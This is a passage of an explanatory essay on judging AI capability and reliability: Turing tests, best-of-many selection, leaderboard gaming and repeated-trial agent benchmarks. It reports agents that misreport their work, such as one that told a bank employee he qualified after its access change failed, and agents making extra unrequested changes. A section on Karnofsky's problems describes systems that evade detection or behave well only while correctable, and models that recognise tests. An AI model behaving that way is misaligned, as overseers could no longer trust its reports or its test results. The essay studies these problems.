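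The proof also assumes that the judge draws questions at random from everything anyone could say. If the judge keeps to subjects that the system handles well, the transcript looks just as impressive but proves nothing. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Only the judge knows whether the questions were fair, so Shieber thinks a Turing test strictly convinces only the person who conducts it, not people who read about it afterwards. He also gives a six-line program that passes two simultaneous tests by sending each judge's messages to the other judge.

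### What interviews with people predict

Employers often infer ability from conversation, and it helps that they already know which abilities occur together in people. An interviewer who hears a candidate talk well about bookkeeping doesn't need to ask whether the candidate can also count, read a calendar and remember what they did that morning.

Job interviews are a mediocre guide to how well someone will do the job. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed decades of research on hiring methods. They looked at the correlation between interview scores and later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. The average was 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers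 on a fixed scale.

An employer interviews two randomly chosen candidates and hires the one who does better. If interview scores and job performance follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 between them means the employer will pick the better worker about 64% of the time. With a correlation of 0.19, that falls to about 56%, not much better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Earlier estimates, 0.51 and 0.38, were higher. Employers see only how the people they hired turn out, and researchers adjust for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustments were too large. Structured interviews still had the highest average validity of all the methods they compared, so the problem isn't that employers are neglecting a much better test.

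Turing tests are closer to unstructured job interviews, since judges ask whatever they like and score an overall impression. That impression is of how human the respondent seems rather than how competent. An employer who chose among human applicants this way would choose badly, even with the background knowledge about people that interviewers can take for granted.

### Whether abilities go together in AI models

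Some of that background knowledge may carry over to machines, which is the best reason to take a pass seriously. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and so do AI models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared dozens of publicly available models on standard benchmarks, from exam questions to arithmetic and programming. A single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in their scores.

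A pass should therefore raise anyone's estimate of what else a system can do, by an amount that depends on how often a system without the other abilities would pass. Suppose an observer gives a new system a 20% chance of being able to do most text-based office work. If systems with that ability pass a hard interview test 90% of the time, and systems without it pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the observer's estimate to 43%. Coaching weakens this evidence, as in Dennett's example of the town in Montana. If developers have coached systems without the ability until they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to 22%.

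The 80% figure probably overstates how closely abilities are linked in leading models. Ruan and colleagues' models varied enormously in size, and a huge model beats a tiny one at nearly everything. There are more exceptions when leading models are compared with each other. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI again found one dominant factor, but also a second. Models that scored high on the second were relatively good at tasks that involve acting through tools over many steps, and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The title refers to "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the typical case.

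Burnham also asked why the scores move together. Skills may generalise, so that a model that improves at one task also improves at others. Or developers may be working on every benchmark at once, in which case the correlation reflects the companies' priorities as much as the nature of the models. A company that put all its effort into conversation could then produce a fluent system that scored much lower on other benchmarks.

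Turing-test results fit the pattern badly. With plain instructions, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o could translate, write programs and summarise a contract, and ELIZA could do little except rearrange the user's words. GPT-4.5 needed a persona to pass, but the persona gave it no new skill. GPT-4o would surely do far better than ELIZA in a two-hour interview with experts, so these exceptions count against short tests more than long ones.

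### Typical and maximum performance

A system may have an ability that doesn't show up in its everyday work. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) distinguishes people's typical performance, which is what they do on an ordinary day, from their maximum performance. A test measures maximum performance when workers know they are being assessed, accept that they should do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly.

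The researchers timed supermarket cashiers on a standard set of groceries and compared the results with the speeds that the checkout equipment recorded during normal shifts. The two speeds were only weakly correlated, at around 0.3 for experienced cashiers and less for new ones. A manager who hired the fastest cashiers in the timed trial would often not have hired the ones who were fastest during normal shifts.

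Software does not get bored or slow down when the supervisor leaves, so part of the gap between maximum and typical performance has no obvious counterpart in machines. But a Turing test still measures maximum performance in other ways. The session is short, the system has one clear task, and somebody has usually chosen the instructions that bring out its best. Ordinary users often write vague instructions and leave out information the system needs. Rapaport suggests asking whether any system has "consistently passed numerous such tests as determined by numerous judges", rather than whether a model has passed. That would come closer to measuring typical performance, though only at conversation.

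### Candidates that behave differently when tested

A bank can't learn from an interview whether a new teller will steal, because an honest candidate and a thief will give the same answers. A patient thief will also balance the till throughout a supervised probation, and a longer probation doesn't help if the teller knows when it ends. The bank needs evidence from times when the teller thinks no one is checking, or it has to check everything.

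Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described similar problems for AI developers in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He named one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who doped for years without being caught. If developers train a system by penalising the bad behaviour they detect, they may get a system that behaves well or one that avoids detection, and the two look alike in tests. He named another after King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and learned how they would treat him only after he had given up his power. Likewise, the way a system behaves while people can correct it may not show how it would behave if they no longer could.

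Karnofsky's other two problems concern systems that do not exist yet. Today's models may be too limited to show the behaviour that developers most want to study, just as mice are imperfect stand-ins for human patients. Future models may be so capable that experience with earlier systems is little help.

A system can exploit the difference between tests and real use only if it can tell them apart, and models have been able to do this fairly well since at least 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. If given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them.

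A machine in a Turing test has to be instructed to imitate a person, and that instruction reveals that the conversation is a test. Even a long run of conversations without a failure therefore limits the machine's failure rate only for conversations it can identify as tests. The rate could be higher in other conversations even if the machine isn't scheming, because it may have learned in training to respond more carefully to text that looks like an exam.

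## Choosing the best of many attempts

Most machines that have taken a Turing test failed it, and the failures rarely make the news. A reported pass is therefore often the best result out of many, which makes it weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. Selection can happen in four ways:

- A system drafts several answers and sends only the best one.
- A developer tries several prompts or model versions and puts forward the best.
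- A contest has several entrants, and the organisers announce the winner's score.
- Many people hold tests over the years, and the first pass anywhere settles the matter.

All four kinds of selection make a good result more likely, but not all of them are misleading. If a system drafts several answers every time and picks the best, its users benefit from the selection just as the judges do. Picking out the best conversations afterwards is misleading, because nobody can arrange to have only the conversations that will turn out well.

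### At least one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

AI researchers use pass@k to mean the chance of passing at least once in k attempts. A system with a 20% chance of passing a test has about an 11% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row, so it has about an 89% chance of passing at least once.

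| Chance of passing one test | At least one pass in 10 | At least one pass in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes programs. They gave it 164 short programming problems and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests (small automatic checks). The best version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each, and produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them with 100 attempts.

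The chance of success varied widely between problems. If it had been 37.7% for every problem, 100 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them. On three problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples, a slightly weaker version of Codex succeeded in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts give only a 39% chance of a correct program. Because of this variation, putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula generally gives a different answer from computing pass@k for each task and then averaging the results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore use the second method in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

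The same caution applies to Turing tests. A 20% chance of passing might mean that the system fools any panel of judges one time in five. It might also mean that one panel in five doesn't know the trick that exposes the system, and that the system always fools those panels. If each test uses a new panel, the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is 89% in both cases. If the same panel judges all ten, the chance is still 89% in the first case but 20% in the second, because the tests are not independent.

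Systems with similarly high pass@k can also differ greatly in how often a single attempt succeeds, which matters most to a user who tries only once. Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. On the banking tasks, its average success rate on a single attempt rose from 48% to 62%, and it improved in the other four areas too. But when they counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with twenty attempts it almost vanished.

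### Why the winner's score is too high

Any score from a limited number of judges is partly luck, and the entrant with the highest score has usually had good luck. If 20 entrants are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above their true level, where the standard deviation measures the typical size of the luck. The figure is about 1.2 for five entrants and about 2.5 for a hundred.

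Suppose 20 chatbots would each fool 20% of judges in the long run, and 30 judges question each of them. The standard deviation of a chatbot's score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. The highest-scoring chatbot will fool about 34% of its judges on average, even though it is no better than the others.

The remedy is to test the winner again with new judges. If all the entrants are equally able, its expected score is then 20%, because the new votes weren't used to choose it. If they differ in ability, the winner is probably better than average, so its second score should fall only part of the way back to the average.

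The highest of many scores can reflect more than luck. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports success rates for GPT-4 with different prompts, ranging from 6% in 18 games to 50% in 855 games. Luck typically moves a score based on 855 games by less than two points, so the best prompt was good. With the same prompt, the older GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 14% of 28 games. The 50% is a fair score for GPT-4 with that prompt, but a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do with instructions written by an ordinary user.

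### Eugene Goostman

The most famous pass before large language models was decided by a single judge. In June 2014, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old boy, had passed the test "for the very first time", at an event at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each had a five-minute chat with each of five programs, with a human alongside for comparison. The pass mark was fooling more than 30% of the judges, and Goostman fooled ten of the thirty, or 33%. Nine would have been exactly 30%, which was not enough to pass.

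The organisers took the 30% from Turing's prediction for the year 2000, and their score sheets let judges answer "unsure". In *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, Warwick and Shah (2016) describe the ten judges as unable to say for certain which partner was the machine. That is a weaker result than believing that the machine was human.

Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reported that AI experts rejected the claim that the program had passed. Even if we accept the pass mark, the result was weak evidence that Goostman could fool more than 30% of judges. It fooled ten judges out of thirty, which is compatible with any long-run rate from about 17% to 53%, and four other programs could also have passed by luck. A program that fools 25% of judges in the long run has about a 20% chance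 of fooling at least ten out of thirty. With five such programs, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three.

The 2014 event wasn't Goostman's first attempt either. It had convinced 25% of the judges at a similar event in 2008 and 29% in 2012. It may have been improving, but a program whose underlying success rate stayed at 29% would also have had better than a one-in-three chance of passing in 2014.

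### Private entries on a public ranking

Developers of today's models face a similar temptation on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models. A user types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. The process resembles a Turing test, except that judges pick the better answer instead of trying to identify the human.

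In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that companies could test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

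Two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, entered to see how much luck was involved, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker could pick the best of several entries while the rival had only one.

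LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. It also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. It rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the amount of variation themselves. By LMArena's own analysis, picking the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

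LMArena is right about the 100 points. Singh and colleagues report their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. But a company that enters many versions is exploiting noise. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good versions would then gain about 20 points on average, more than the gap that contained four other models. For selection to add 100 points, the versions would have to differ a lot in quality, and much of the gain would then be real.

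The two sides largely agree that the solution is to collect fresh votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions, but a score from such tests stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Adding new votes to the old ones reduces the inflation slowly, since half of it remains if half the votes date from before the selection.

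Fresh votes also don't help if they are for a different model from the one people can use. In April 2025 the operator said that the Llama 4 model on its ranking had been customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also gave the publicly released version its own entry. Under the 2026 policy, the operator removes a model from the ranking if the released version differs from the one it tested before release.

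### The first pass anywhere

Milestone questions depend on the best result from all the tests anyone holds. The Metaculus question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test closes on the first credible report that some AI has passed a well-designed one. A hundred earlier failures would not change the outcome.

The Loebner silver medal, which required fooling two of four judges, shows how much choosing the best of many attempts can matter. A bot that fools each judge with a probability of 20% has about an 18% chance of winning silver in one contest, and about an 86% chance of winning it at least once in ten. A perfect imitator, whose judges could only guess, would win silver in a single contest about 69% of the time. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* also points out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. A single contest therefore separates the two bots fairly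 well. But knowing only that a bot won silver at least once in ten contests tells us very little, because both bots would probably have done so.

A pass is weaker evidence of a strong system when it could have come from any of many attempts. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that current systems are strong and pass a given test 60% of the time, and an 80% chance that they are weak and pass only 5% of the time. If a system passes a single test announced in advance, the observer should raise the 20% to 75%. If the observer learns only that there was at least one pass in twenty tests, the 20% should rise only to 28%, because weak systems would pass at least one of the twenty 64% of the time.

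Publishing the result of every attempt would remove most of the problem, since one pass and nineteen failures are clear evidence of a weak system. Requiring an immediate repeat would help nearly as much. The weak system in this example has a 1 in 400 chance of passing two tests in a row, so its chance of passing at least one of twenty double tests is about 5%, compared with 64% for twenty single tests.

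Selection may have had little effect on the hardest milestone tests so far, because they are expensive and people rarely hold them. If nobody gathers a panel of experts for two hours each, the first pass could come years after a system becomes capable of it. Forecasting the first pass therefore partly means forecasting how many people will hold the test and how strict their judges will be.

### Building for the test

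A fresh test corrects for luck but not for preparation. According to Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. Dennett's town that hires a few musicians and a cook to pass as a great city is an example. It would pass on every visit, and a machine built for the Turing test may likewise pass every time.

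Jason Hutchens, who programmed the winner of the 1996 Loebner Prize, later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", according to University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. He argued that Turing's imitation game was an inadequate test of intelligence because it relied solely on fooling people, which could be very easy.

Singh and colleagues measured a similar effect in modern models by varying the share of a model's training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. When that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra training brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would win over human voters. This objection fairly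 limits what the result shows about the ranking, but the model's score still more than doubled with little sign of broader improvement.

Selection makes the problem worse, because choosing the highest score favours whatever raises scores. Suppose twenty entrants' scores depend equally and independently on ability, preparation for this particular test and luck. On average, only a third of the winner's lead comes from ability. A second test of the same kind removes the third that came from luck. Judges can remove the third that came from preparation only by testing something the developers didn't prepare for.

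### When users get the best of many

Selection is legitimate when it is part of the product. If a system writes a hundred programs, runs each through a reliable check and delivers one that works, the other ninety-nine matter to its users only for their cost. Codex's 77.5% success rate would be real performance for those users if they had the same unit tests.

Most users don't have tests to check the answers. Chen and colleagues say that pass@k amounts to letting an "oracle" that already knows the tests pick the best answer. They also tried doing without the oracle by choosing the program that the model gave the highest average probability per word or symbol. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. Across many attempts, the model could produce a correct program for more than three quarters of the problems, but choosing by probability achieved only about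 a sixth of the possible gain over a single attempt.

Harder tasks also need a more accurate checker. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, and the system is right in 20% of its attempts, about 96% of the accepted answers are correct. If the system is right in only 1% of its attempts, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating more attempts doesn't raise the share of correct answers, because it also produces more wrong ones for the checker to let through. Best-of-many works well for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line, but much less well for legal advice, where checking the answer may take nearly as much expertise as writing it.

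In a Turing test, the machine can use its own checker to choose among draft replies. If it passes, the result applies to the whole system, including the checker. The machine can't use the judges' verdicts to choose replies, because the judges give them only after the conversation ends. A developer who runs ten full tests and publishes the best one has used the judges to choose among attempts, and customers won't have judges to do this for them.

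Developers can still explore as much as they like, as long as they then settle on one version of the system and test it afresh. Jones and Bergen did this with their persona prompt, so its 73% win rate isn't just the luckiest of many scores. Registering hypotheses in advance also makes it harder to drop a disappointing result. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* registered five hypotheses, including one that GPT-4 would do better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 54% and GPT-3.5 scored 50%, which was not a significant difference, and the paper reported that the prediction had failed. The organisers of a milestone test could likewise name the exact model, its instructions and the number of judges beforehand, and publish the result whether or not the machine passes.

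## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, suits a user who can discard the failures. An airline whose software issues refunds can't do that, because handling a request correctly once doesn't undo a refund to the wrong passenger another time.

### The chance that every attempt succeeds

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure for work like this, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k is p^k, so a system that handles a request correctly 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row.

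Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c out of n runs succeeded, the obvious estimate is (c/n)^k, but on average this is too high. Yao and colleagues instead work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose a system succeeds in three runs out of four. There are six ways to choose two of the four runs, and three of those pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Squaring 75% gives 56%, because it lets the same successful run count twice. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 from the same four runs is 100%.

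τ-bench itself is a set of customer service tasks for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over many steps. A language model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent looks up records, follows a written policy and makes changes such as a return or a rebooking. A program then compares the database with the only correct final state. In 2024 the best agent, based on GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

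### 507 business tasks, twenty times each

GPT-4o is now an old model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind on 18 models, including some of the strongest of 2026. The researchers built a simulated workplace called Thinkingbox, with 507 tasks at five invented companies: a shop, a hotel booking firm, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consultancy.

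Each task starts with a message from a simulated customer or employee. The message often leaves out information the agent needs, which the simulated person gives only if asked. The agent has around thirty tools for reading and changing records, and a company policy that can be more than 3,000 words long. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the expected result. The agent can take any steps to reach that result, but it fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or it made an extra change, such as opening a duplicate support ticket. For 30 of the tasks, its final message must also meet certain requirements.

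Li and colleagues then kept resetting all the records and starting again until each model had tried each task twenty times. The table shows how often five of the models succeeded, and how many of the 507 tasks each solved in all, some or none of its twenty attempts.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
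| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best score on single attempts, 66.5%, but it solved only 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a percentage point apart on single attempts, yet their published scores for solving a task all twenty times (pass^20) are 46.9% and 17.6%.

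Those last two scores are slightly high. Li and colleagues used the simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, which scores a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts as 36%. They chose it because the stricter estimate gives zero to any task with a single failure, and so can't distinguish between weak models. If we count only the tasks solved in all 20 attempts, GPT-6 Astra scores 45.6% and Kimi-K3 scores 13.4%. The 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 matches the strict count.

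Twenty successes in twenty attempts is also a fairly small sample. By the formula for flawless runs, the failure rate on that task could still be as high as 14%.

Most of the failures would look like finished jobs to someone who read only the messages, as a judge in a Turing test does. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended with a proper closing message. In 67%, the last tool it used had also reported no error. In 43% of the failed attempts, the agent had left behind at least one change that the task didn't call for.

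In one failed attempt, an employee of the digital bank asked for permission to edit a system he could only read. The policy required the agent to treat this as a new access request. The agent tried to grant the access directly, and the tool returned an error because the employee already had some access. The agent never recovered from this error, though it told the employee he qualified.

The tasks are reconstructions of confidential business cases, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they represent office work in general. They are easier than real work in some ways, because the simulated customers are patient, never change their minds and aren't meant to misremember anything, and because the researchers removed tasks with more than one defensible outcome. But some failures aren't the agent's fault. Technical errors counted as failures, and an automated audit found an unsupported claim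 in about 6% of the simulated customers' follow-up messages, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. Some of the variation between attempts therefore comes from the customer or the equipment, as it would in a real company.

### Variation between runs and between tasks

If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its chance of solving a given task twenty times in a row would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. It would probably not have done so for any of the 507 tasks. It did so for 241 of them, so most of its consistency comes from tasks that it solves nearly every time.

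The result of an attempt varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder for the system than others, and the system may also do better on one run than on the next. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources with a standard result in statistics. If p is the system's chance of solving a particular task, and m is the average of p over all tasks, then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

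The left side is the total variance in the outcome of a single attempt at a randomly chosen task. The average of p(1 − p) is the variance due to differences between runs, and the variance of p is due to differences between tasks. If a system always solves some tasks and never solves the others, p(1 − p) is zero for every task, so all the variance is between tasks. All of it is between runs if p is the same for every task.

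The standard errors that Li and colleagues publish imply that only about 15% of the variation for GPT-6 Astra is between runs, compared with slightly more than half for Kimi-K3.

Single attempts can't reveal this difference, because the total depends only on the average success rate. A tester who draws tasks at random and tries each one once will see both models succeed about 58% of the time, no matter how many tasks are drawn. To tell the models apart, the tester has to repeat the same task from a fresh start, which the rules of the milestone Turing tests don't require. A judge can repeat a question during an interview, but the machine's first answer is already part of the conversation by then.

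The difference matters to a company that wants to use the system. Suppose one system always handles six of the company's ten types of request correctly and always fails on the other four, while another has a 60% chance of success on every type. Both average 60%, but their pass^20 scores are 60% and 0.004%. As with Shieber's threshold of one half, the company can work around the first system's failures but has to check everything the second one does.

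The second system is better for work that allows retries. With five attempts and a reliable check, it would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, while retrying wouldn't help the first system. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once, and GPT-6 Astra solved 71%. But Li and colleagues could restore the records after each attempt, whereas a bank that has sent a payment to the wrong account can't simply start again.

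A high average can also hide tasks that an update made worse. The extra training that Milletarì and Kundu studied raised a model's average success rate on 104 banking tasks, but its success rate fell on 28 of them. Chance could explain about half of the changes in either direction. A company that had trusted the old model with certain tasks would still need to test the new one on all of them.

It is hard to predict which tasks a system will fail on. GPT-6 Astra never solved 147 of the tasks, but Kimi-K3 solved at least 116 of those at least once, so most of them weren't impossible or badly set. A new customer request isn't marked as one the agent can or can't handle. The line of business gives some indication, since Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at the shop's tasks and 50% at the hotel firm's. Within one company, though, a person or another system has to recognise the requests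 that the agent is likely to get wrong.

### Four kinds of reliability

Recognising likely failures is one of the four parts of reliability that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- **Robustness** is whether the agent still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or the data arrive in another format.
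- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does.

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark that required browsing the web and working with files, and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. The other 24 were excluded because they had errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

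The protocol called for five runs of each task under the same conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each request, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Where a model allowed it, they minimized the setting that controls random choice, but results still differed between runs. They suggest that one cause is small differences in how busy servers carry out the arithmetic.

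Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only a little more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to take the same kinds of steps from run to run, but in different orders. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do a task.

Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The latest models were modestly better with reworded requests. The robustness score may understate the problem because it compares average success before and after the change. If rewording made a model fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed, the model would still receive a full score.

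Recent models clearly improved in two ways. They broke rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their confidence also became better calibrated, so when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every task is perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. The models' ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse at it.

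Princeton University hosts an online version of the results, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which also covers 15 agents and the same two benchmarks. Its *Key Findings* page repeats the conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy. The paper's 15 models do not include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two most consistent models in Thinkingbox, so the trend does not cover them.

Two of the tracker's pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how much the conclusion depends on the definition of consistency. Accuracy was 60.3% for GPT-5.2 and 79.5% for the newer GPT-5.5. The corresponding scores for consistent outcomes were 0.795 and 0.829, hardly any change. For each task this score is

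(2p − 1)^2,

where p is now the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if every run succeeds, but it is also 1 if every run fails. A task that goes from always failing to always succeeding therefore leaves the score unchanged.

This seems to account for most of the difference between the two models. Their published scores fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks better than five runs, with GPT-5.2 succeeding in some runs and failing in others on six tasks, and GPT-5.5 on five. If that is right, there were 12 or 13 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved every time, and 18 or 19 that GPT-5.5 did. An airline would regard that as a large gain in reliability, even though the consistency score barely changed.

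GPT-5.5 was also better than GPT-5.2 at distinguishing its successes from its failures. If we pick one of its successes and one of its failures at random, there is a 72% chance that it was more confident about the success. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 57%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Neither is good enough for a company to rely on the agent to identify which of its results need checking.

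These results cover one airline and 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did worse on open-ended tasks. *Agent*, the tracker's summary page for the model, gives an overall consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a language model to judge rule-breaking. They call their choice of measures subjective and say that reducing randomness may have made agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

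### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways unless that accuracy is perfect. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that developers need only make systems more capable and reliability will follow. They agree that a system that never fails is perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

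The more times a system must repeat a task, the more a small failure rate matters. For a given average success rate m, pass^20, the chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task, ranges from m^20, when every task has the same chance of success, to m, when the system solves each task either always or never.

| Average success on one attempt | Lowest possible pass^20 | Highest possible pass^20 |
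|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 0.03% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 12% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% |

An average of 66.5% tells us almost nothing about pass^20. If the average is 99.9%, it nearly determines pass^20, and measuring twenty repetitions separately would add little. But the average becomes less informative as the number of repetitions grows. With an average of 99.9%, the chance that a thousand attempts all succeed could be anywhere from 37% to 99.9%.

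The Thinkingbox results give the objection some support. The six models with the best scores on single attempts also have the six best pass^20 scores, so more capable models do tend to be more consistent. But the order within the group changes, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth place to second. Lower down, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in more single attempts than Claude Opus 4.6 (43% versus 32%) but had a lower pass^20 (6% versus 15.5%). Choosing between those two on average success would therefore favor the model that is much less likely to get a task right every time.

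Even a perfect average would apply only to the tasks and wording in the test. A system that solves every task as the testers wrote it might still fail when a customer words the same request differently. To rule this out, testers have to reword the requests, which means measuring robustness.

Consistency is not always worth having. Rabanser and colleagues accept that someone using a brainstorming tool would not want the same list of ideas every time, and they suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the job.

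### How consistent people are

People's performance varies too. A customer who calls the same helpline twice may well get two different answers. Supermarket cashiers who were fastest in a timed trial were often not the fastest on an ordinary shift. An agent that fails on some runs could still be more consistent than the staff it would replace.

In a small measurement of human agreement for the Thinkingbox project, two reviewers separately judged whether 120 messages from the simulated customers contained unsupported claims. They used the same written rules and evidence, and agreed on 114 messages, or 95%. When they discussed the other six, one reviewer changed two decisions and the other changed four.

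Careful people with clear rules therefore disagreed about one message in twenty. But they were judging short messages, which is much simpler than rebooking a group of hotel guests under a long policy. The figure also measures how often two people agree, and one person repeating the exercise might be more or less consistent. Li and colleagues compare models with each other, so their results don't show whether a support team would get more or less than 47.5% of the tasks right every time.

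The same test would be difficult to run on a person. The researchers could erase everything from an agent's previous attempt, but a clerk would remember the case by the second or third time. It would be more practical to have twenty different clerks each do every task once. For a company this might also be the fairer comparison, since its customers get whichever clerk is free. The clerks would need to pass the same checks as the agents, including the rule that a single wrong value anywhere in the records counts as a failure.

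## Rare failures and very large numbers of uses

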